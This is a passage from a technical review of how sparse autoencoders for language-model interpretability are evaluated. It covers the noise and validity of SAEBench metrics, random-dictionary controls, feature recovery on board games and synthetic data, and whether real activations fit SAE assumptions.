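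$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and the factor 2.78 sets the confidence level at 95%, allowing for the rough estimate of s that five runs give. For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. If a JumpReLU SAE scores 0.74 and a TopK SAE 0.72, the gap of 0.02 could easily be chance, and the researcher should not call either one better. On sae-probes, where s is 0.001, the same gap would be five times the threshold.

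A gap that passes this test shows only that two particular SAEs differ. To show that one design is better than another, it also has to exceed the variation between training runs, which can be much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained with five different seeds on the same Gemma layer. In one set of runs, the standard deviation on the 113 probing tasks with one latent was 0.004, four times what Chanin found by repeating the evaluation of one SAE. By the same formula, two designs with one SAE each would have to differ by about 0.016. On RAVEL the standard deviation was 0.009, which raises the threshold from 0.004 to about 0.035. These figures are rough because the two studies used different SAEs, but they are relevant to SAEBench, which also compares designs using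 one SAE for each setting.

### Scores that fall as training goes on

A metric of SAE quality should normally rise as an SAE trains. To check this, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated each at 28 points during training.

Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL all improved. TPP and SCR declined for all four SAEs when the tests switched off 50 or more latents, and SCR also declined for both BatchTopK SAEs at the usual setting of ten. There was already reason to doubt TPP. SAEBench had found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on it than SAEs trained on the real model, though it cautioned that scores from different models are hard to compare.

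Training can make an SAE worse in some respects, so a score that falls during training does not by itself prove that the metric is broken. The SAEBench team had noticed in 2024 that absorption increases with training, and a metric sensitive to absorption might correctly fall as a result. The case against SCR and TPP is stronger because they also failed on data where the right answer was known.

Chanin also compared the gaps between the four SAEs' scores with how much each score fluctuated between checkpoints. For squared reconstruction error, the gaps were 14 times as large as the fluctuations. They were five to seven times as large for sae-probes, 2.6 times for RAVEL and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. Chanin had chosen these SAEs for being very different.

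Most papers compare SAEs that are much more alike, so a second experiment used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of prefix lengths drawn at each training step. Chanin trained each version from three seeds, for a total of 12 SAEs, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version, the seed and the moment of evaluation. The version was a clear source of variation for only 7 of 34 metric settings. Four of these were basic measurements, three of reconstruction and one of the share of latents still alive. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent and sae-probes with five latents.

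For SCR with ten latents, the version accounted for 9% of the variation, the seed for 45% and the moment of evaluation for the rest. For the original sparse probing test with one latent, the version accounted for 5% and the seed for 71%. On both metrics, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

The experiment can't rule out that the four versions are about equally good, in which case a sound metric should not separate them. Luck alone would produce three different winners from three seeds with a probability of about 0.38. Still, most comparisons of SAE variants try to measure differences of this size, and a researcher who trained each version once would have found a winner on every metric.

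### Scores when the features are known

A metric could be steady and sensitive and still measure the wrong thing. For the remaining test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data set with known features. The experiment ranks these SAEs by a benchmark score and by how closely their decoder directions match the true features, then compares the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

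Sparse probing did well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. It separated bad SAEs from decent ones but did not show which of the decent ones were good. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP's correlation was practically zero (−0.03) at its usual setting of ten latents. It was 0.42 for features that the SAEs were too small to include, where a good metric should have no correlation.

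SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the true directions in its decoder and the true feature values as its output. Even when SCR used ten latents, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each of those figures comes from only five SAEs.

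A possible explanation is that SCR switches off a fixed number of latents, regardless of how many represent the concept. If an ideal SAE stores gender in one latent, switching off ten removes nine that have nothing to do with gender, and some of those may help to recognise the profession. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents would lose fewer unrelated latents. This would also explain why the correlation turned negative as more latents were switched off.

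This test cannot be applied to automated interpretability, which needs real text, or to RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Whether either one measures quality is therefore still an open question, however steady their scores are.

### What happened when the decoder was shuffled

Another check in the audit reveals a gap in the metrics that otherwise did best. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. The resulting dictionary is useless because a latent that fires on French text, for example, now adds an unrelated direction to the reconstruction.

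| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The damage did not affect automated interpretability or either kind of probing, because these metrics depend only on when latents fire. The recovery premise, however, is mainly about the decoder's directions. The probing scores do contain indirect evidence about those directions, since SAEs with better directions also tended to do better at sparse probing on artificial data. But among the metrics other than reconstruction that test the decoder directly on a real model, only RAVEL passed the audit.

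### Which of the rankings survive

The reconstruction results are fairly reliable where the differences are large. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, squared error separated them much better than sae-probes did, and the loss-recovered metric separated them somewhat better. On four similar Matryoshka SAEs, squared error still did better than sae-probes, but loss recovered did worse than the one-latent version of sae-probes. The ReLU SAE's last place also agrees with several other teams' findings. The order of the designs near the top is less certain because each setting was trained only once.

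Two of Matryoshka's five wins, on SCR and TPP, are now weak evidence because Chanin recommends against using either metric. The team itself described the win on sparse probing as narrow. All the designs scored within a small range on that test, which was the old 35-task version, where a gap under 0.035 means little.

RAVEL's overall score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. Each part varied by nearly 0.02 between repeated evaluations, but the average varied by only 0.001, evidently because evaluations that scored higher on one part scored lower on the other. Chanin therefore recommends using the average and not the separate parts. A lead on the average is evidence in Matryoshka's favour, though it could still reflect variation between training runs. The benchmark's edits concern only cities and Nobel Prize winners.

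Absorption is the best supported of the five, though nobody has audited it in the same way. *SAEBench* reports gaps of 30% to 40% between Matryoshka and the other designs on absorption and SCR, far larger than the differences the audit found unreliable elsewhere. The nested loss was designed to reduce absorption, the theory explains why it should, and Bussmann and colleagues found a similarly large drop with the older version of the test. But the reversal of the ReLU result shows that dead latents can also lower the absorption score, so an audit of this metric would have to check for that as well as for noise.

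The finding that wider dictionaries perform worse holds up for absorption but not for SCR or TPP. The ReLU SAE's lead on single-latent probing is also doubtful until someone replicates it on the 113 tasks with several training runs.

SAEBench's most general conclusion was that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results on other metrics. Noise would produce some of that mismatch even if every metric measured the same quality. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the metrics ranked them moderately alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs the correlation was only 0.08. SAEBench's conclusion is therefore well supported where the differences are large, as with Matryoshka's lower absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. It is a much weaker explanation of why gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored alike. They may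 be equally good, or the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already argued, when they introduced their artificial data, that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to detect improvements in architecture.

Small improvements from one variant to the next add up to progress only if researchers can tell which ones are real. If they choose the best variant by a noisy score, they may base the next design on a difference that arose by chance.

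### Other ways to score an SAE

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to remove one source of noise, the language model that judges whether latents are interpretable. Their benchmark uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story describes an immensely powerful computer and the second describes a device that can't add two numbers. GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, but scoring an SAE requires no judge, so the same SAE always gets the same score.

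For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent over each story, giving two lists V₁ and V₂. A contrast score C is the largest difference between them for any single latent, after rescaling. An independence score I is the largest departure of V₁ + V₂ from its average over all the stories. The final score subtracts a penalty for SAEs with many active latents:

$$\text{score} = C + I - 0.25\,S$$

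where S measures how many latents are active. When Gulko and colleagues compared SAEs two at a time, their score agreed with SAEBench's automated interpretability about which was better in 77.3% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation was 0.71.

This agreement is not fully independent, because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 to give the closest match to SAEBench's scores and report the match on the same SAEs. Without the penalty, the agreement was 70.1% and the correlation 0.55. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores to match. Because both C and I depend on a single latent in each pair of stories, an SAE could score well with a few excellent latents and thousands of poor ones. CE-Bench is repeatable and approximates one SAEBench metric with little compute, but the shuffled decoder showed that metric to be incomplete. Gulko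 and colleagues suggest using CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, alongside other metrics.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that metrics have accumulated without a stated goal, and compare them to the epicycles added to Ptolemaic astronomy. They propose starting from what an explanation needs. In their view, it needs units that each stand for one concept, do not duplicate one another, and together cover everything relevant, with few enough active on any input for a person to follow.

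Zhang and Wang's main practical complaint is that most evaluations weight every latent equally, although a few latents supply much of the activation. Across hundreds of SAEs, including SAEBench's, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. They find that the latents with the largest share of activation are systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. SAEBench's automated interpretability test would rarely detect this, because it has the same sampling problem as the human ratings of JumpReLU latents. A random sample of 1,000 latents from 65,000 has only about a one-in-seven chance of including any of the ten that fire most often.

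Evaluation practice has only partly changed since the audit. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, from October 2026, reports results on the 113 probing tasks and RAVEL over five training seeds, much as Chanin advised. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which appeared three months after the audit, still uses TPP and treats a higher score as a sign of a better SAE.

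## Do trained SAEs recover known features and beat random controls?

SAEBench can show that one SAE scores higher than another, but not that either has found what the language model represents. To test this, researchers have used SAEs in cases where they already knew the features, and have compared trained SAEs with random controls that had little to learn or little to find.

### Pieces on a board

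Board games are more realistic than artificial data, and unlike ordinary text they come with a list of facts that a model ought to represent. Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. Each model saw only lists of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can recover the board position from its activations. A good SAE should therefore have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128.

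Their first measure, coverage, tests single latents. It treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector and gives it an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, P, is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of true cases on which it fires. Suppose a latent fires on 100 positions, 90 of which have a knight on f3, and the data contain 180 positions with a knight on f3. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.64. Coverage is the F1 of the best latent for each fact, averaged over all facts.

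The second measure, board reconstruction, combines latents. For each fact, it takes every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 and predicts that the fact is true whenever any of them fires.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
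| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs on trained models clearly beat the control. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so each of the 768 facts is true about 4% of the time on average. A latent that fired on every position would therefore score about 0.08, and the SAE on the untrained chess model scores barely higher.

But the best SAEs had no good single latent for many of the facts. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that most of the information is in the SAEs, but divided among latents that each cover only some of the relevant positions. The probes had an advantage because they were trained with labels. The researchers also chose the list of facts, and the model may divide up the board differently. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of king and rook would lower coverage without being a mistake.

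These tests also provide some of the best evidence that the early variants made progress. Gated SAEs and SAEs trained with p-annealing both had higher coverage than the original L1 design, even though no SAE is trained to maximize coverage. Doubling the dictionary to 8,192 latents improved both board measures, although the usual plot of fidelity against L0 showed no difference.

### Planted directions

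In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the artificial-data experiment mentioned earlier in connection with Matryoshka SAEs. They drew 3,200 unrelated directions at random in a space of only 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right settings from the start, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They then checked whether the latent closest to each planted direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

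When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs therefore missed less of a typical activation than the recovery rates suggest, but they still fell far short of a complete list of features.

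TopK is also the oldest of the four, so on this test the three later designs failed to recover features that an earlier one recovered. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions than a limit that holds only on average. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the flexibility that improved BatchTopK's reconstruction also kept it from recovering the features.

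### A benchmark with a different winner

Matryoshka SAEs rank first on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features present at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can appear only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real language models have more features than any SAE has latents.

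Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted directions best and had the highest average F1, about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came next, and the original L1 design did poorly. Simple probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. SAE latents therefore detect features less well than ordinary probes, even when the format premise is true by construction.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the planted directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error.

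Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results don't contradict its success. The two studies do disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, and the family trees in SynthSAEBench don't seem to explain why. Matryoshka's nested loss was designed for general and specific features, but it still came last when Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on that benchmark. With 100 active latents, the average similarity to the planted directions was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.5 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and 0.38 for Matryoshka.

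The disagreement must therefore come mainly from how the two teams trained and scored their SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to the data and gave each Matryoshka prefix its own auxiliary loss, which left fewer dead latents and improved the scores. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. The dictionaries may also have differed in width. A latent that points equally towards four perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.5 with each, so 4,096 latents could not average much above 0.5 over 16,384 features. A score of 0.83 implies either a wider dictionary or an average taken over latents instead of features.

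Nobody has yet tuned all four designs equally well on the same synthetic dataset, so it is unclear which recovers features best. Metric-learning researchers had the same problem when different implementations of one loss gave very different scores.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Real activations have no answer key. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether SAEs with random parts would score as well as fully trained ones. They made three controls:

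- The frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction and never changes it. The encoder trains as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder fixes at random the pattern that each latent responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder train.

Their summary of the results sounds damaging. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the controls scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's test of editing facts. But these figures come from different controls. The full results for BatchTopK, with about 160 active latents, are more mixed:

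| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder does well on probing because probing depends only on when latents fire, which its encoder could still learn. It scores far below the trained SAE on RAVEL, which uses the decoder's directions. Those directions were also only partly random, because the researchers drew them to vary in the same way as real activations. With completely random directions, explained variance fell to 0.43.

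The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that matches the trained SAE on RAVEL, and it can learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of any given feature. They conclude that these latents are very unlikely to align with features. But a latent of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of

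$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The researchers also tried tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, which reduce the largest possible component to 0.44 and 0.31. The RAVEL score fell to 0.71 and 0.68, respectively, compared with 0.56 when the same kind of random directions were frozen completely. This suggests that learned directions help with editing, though a rough approximation to them is nearly as good.

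Statistical tests are further evidence that trained SAEs and controls are not equal. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and compared trained SAEs with several controls at three layers of two language models. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Three runs are too few to show that the remaining differences are zero. At two of the three layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL, so the metric could hardly have distinguished good directions from bad ones.

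The frozen encoder results are the clearest reason to be cautious about existing scores. The encoder's latents respond to random patterns, yet about 30% of them scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, and the encoder reached 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50. A fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above chance on the probing test, so a random encoder achieves well over half of that improvement. The test picks the best latent, and among more than 70,000 latents, a few will fit almost any concept by luck.

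Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that TopK succeeded with planted directions because the data was simple. That does not follow, because metrics on which random controls do nearly as well as trained SAEs can't show whether TopK recovers more of a language model's features than its rivals do. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend training the three controls alongside any new design.

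### A task on which the random decoder lost

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) had earlier used a frozen decoder on a task whose relevant features were known. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer depends on the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear.

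They first built a dictionary using labels. The direction for a name in a given role was the average activation over all prompts with that name in that role, minus the overall average. Replacing one such direction with another changed the model's prediction in the intended way more than 80% of the time. They then tried to make the same changes with SAEs of the original L1 design. For each prompt, they searched for a few latents to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to that of the altered prompt.

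In SAEs trained on sentences of this type, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so training the decoder directions clearly helped when only a few latents could be edited.

However, SAEs trained on general web text, as most are, did no better than the frozen ones and often needed changes to 32 or more latents. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might have helped. Still, the experiment shows that a trained dictionary can beat a random one but gives no evidence that dictionaries trained on general web text do.

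They also found a case where SAEs missed a feature that the model was using. In one part of GPT-2 Small, the activations contain both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either affects the model's answer by a similar amount. The SAEs learned latents for many of the recipient names but few for the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the recipient directions, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names, which showed that the small difference in strength had been enough to make the SAEs miss them.

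### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they used the model as it was before training. For comparison, they also gave the trained model new random noise in place of each token, even when a token repeated.

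Automated interpretability scores for the randomised models were often close to those for the trained model, while scores with noise were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest model sizes, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

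$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are present, but their directions are new. An SAE can then learn a latent for a particular word, and a description of that latent will predict its activity very well. Shi and colleagues point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it in words.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, looking for a difference that the scores had missed. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if latents there represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, and latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs find more in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing more.

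The board-game SAEs easily passed the same control. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language are already sparse in the text, while concepts in chess need not be. The task also matters, because a list of moves does not give the current position of every piece. A trained model has to compute the positions, which a random network does not do. Recovery tests are more convincing when they use features that the model has to compute.

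### When one direction dominates the score

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a further weakness of explained variance. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, language models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score however poorly it reconstructs the rest.

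If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the direction}}{\text{share unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

If the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that fully captures that direction but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.67% of the total. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

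The same direction can also mislead researchers about which latents matter. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). One latent along the direction can do this with a value of 10. Two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a value of 6.25, do it equally well because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor the single latent as long as both solutions fit within its limit on active latents, so different training runs learn different combinations. If a researcher switches off one latent of the pair, the vertical parts no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse, which makes the latent look important.

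In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important by this test had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem, and gated SAEs had it in some models. The original L1 design did not have it in any of the eight language models on which Delisle and Tan compared the designs, and at least 95% of its 50 most important latents recurred in each. The L1 penalty is 10 for the single latent and 12.5 for the pair, so training favors the single latent.

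The later designs had dropped the L1 penalty to fix shrinkage, which also removed a useful preference for simple solutions. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

They also propose leaving the dominant direction out of the SAE's training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top latents recurred in the affected models. The error on the rest of the activation fell in every model, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others.

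The Gemma 2 models, which SAEBench and the frozen controls mainly used, have a weaker dominant direction, and their most important latents recurred reliably without any repair. Explained variance was only slightly distorted in the first Gemma Scope. In Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall share. For a set of SAEs released for Qwen models, it was about 99 times the overall share, but nearly all of that difference disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations.

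## Do the activations of real models fit the assumptions behind SAEs?

Researchers build artificial data so that every activation is a sparse sum of single directions, as SAEs assume, but a language model's activations may not have this form. From 2024, researchers looked for features that need more than one direction. They also trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations to see whether each run learned the same latents.

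### Circles for days and months

In May 2024, a month before TopK SAEs appeared, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) described features that a single direction cannot represent. Any two-dimensional feature can be written as the sum of two one-dimensional ones, so the definition has to exclude features that are only combinations of simpler ones. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. A location might split into latitude and longitude, two ordinary features. Breeds of dog are also reducible if only one is active at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible, because the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values and both are usually nonzero.

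Real activations rarely meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first measures how strongly the two coordinates depend on each other after a rotation chosen to make that dependence as weak as possible. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. This share is at least half when two features lie on separate axes and are never active together. It is only 29% when the points are the seven corners of a regular heptagon, because a line can pass through at most two corners.

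Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidate multidimensional features. An SAE trained to use few latents at a time will cover a circle with many latents that point in neighbouring directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups formed circles, which showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. They had picked out these three groups by eye, and the two scores combined ranked them 9th, 15th and 28th.

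To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. They then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains enough information for later layers to identify the starting day, but the experiment does not show how those layers calculate the answer. GPT-2 also has clear circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

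SAEs worked rather well as a search tool in this study. The plane that Engels and colleagues found by grouping latents carried over to neighbouring layers much better than one they fitted directly to activations. But no single latent described the circle, so the useful unit was the group. They also found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

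### Twelve directions can also make a circle

The circle that months form in a model's activations may come from correlations between ordinary one-dimensional features rather than from a two-dimensional feature. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that correlated features sometimes merged in their toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlations can also arrange ordinary features in a ring.

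They trained a small autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word is one feature, either present or absent. "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August", and a compressed representation can use this pattern by giving related words similar directions. The presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as did the months in the first two principal components of the raw word lists. A linear readout still recovered every month almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

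Prieto and colleagues contrast such yes-or-no features with features that store a quantity. In another experiment, they trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared twice, so correlations could not explain any structure. The network arranged the cities as a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those coordinates. A plot of a circle or a map is therefore not enough to settle the question, because researchers also need to know whether the model uses positions on it as quantities.

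Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to use the circle to do calendar sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six to eight and converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made the model answer addition prompts with 14, or sometimes 114. The sum appears around layer 18, but a circle for the answer does not form at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment if the circle stores the starting day and other parts of the model do the arithmetic.

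In that machinery, the model stores the intermediate sum as positions on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using ordinary addition, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to make the circles ten times as large. Each circle needs a sine and a cosine, both of which are single directions. Unlike the latents of a standard SAE, they take negative as well as positive values and are rarely zero. Numbers therefore look like a better counterexample to the format premise than the weekday circle, which may have been a poor one.

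### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Spokes, not a Ring* whether positions between the weekdays on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

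Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle. In web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

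These results fit the assumptions behind SAEs better than a ring would. Each spoke is a fixed direction along which strength varies, which a latent can represent, and seven latents could cover the week with one active at a time. However, weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

A continuous circle would be harder. Suppose a feature takes every position on a circle of radius 1 equally often, and an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The average squared error is

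$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)$$

This gives an error of 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16. The error keeps falling as latents are added, even though the feature has only two dimensions.

Work on real models has found something similar. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts such as years, colours and temperature. The SAEs needed far more latents for each concept than the number of dimensions it occupied, and individual latents responded to overlapping ranges of values. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents for decades and others for the last digit. Shi and colleagues also cite a counting task in which a language model manipulates a curved representation of the number of characters. In such cases, describing one latent identifies only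 a region of the curve.

### The part that SAEs leave out

If activations were sparse sums of directions, a wide enough SAE should eventually explain nearly all of them. In a second study (2025), Engels and other co-authors measured how the unexplained share of variance falls with dictionary width h, using SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. According to Shi and colleagues, the best fit was

$$U(h) = 0.186 + 2.708\, h^{-0.317}$$

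The formula gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. Extrapolated to an infinitely wide dictionary, it still gives 18.6%, though that remainder may come from SAE training rather than from the activations.

The leftover has structure. A linear function of the original activation predicted its size well (R² between 0.70 and 0.95) and its direction with varying success (0.15 to 0.72). Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Engels and his co-authors attribute the leftover to rare features the SAE has not learned, errors the SAE itself introduces, and a dense component that is active nearly all the time. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing anything dense, so this component would violate the format premise without being noise.

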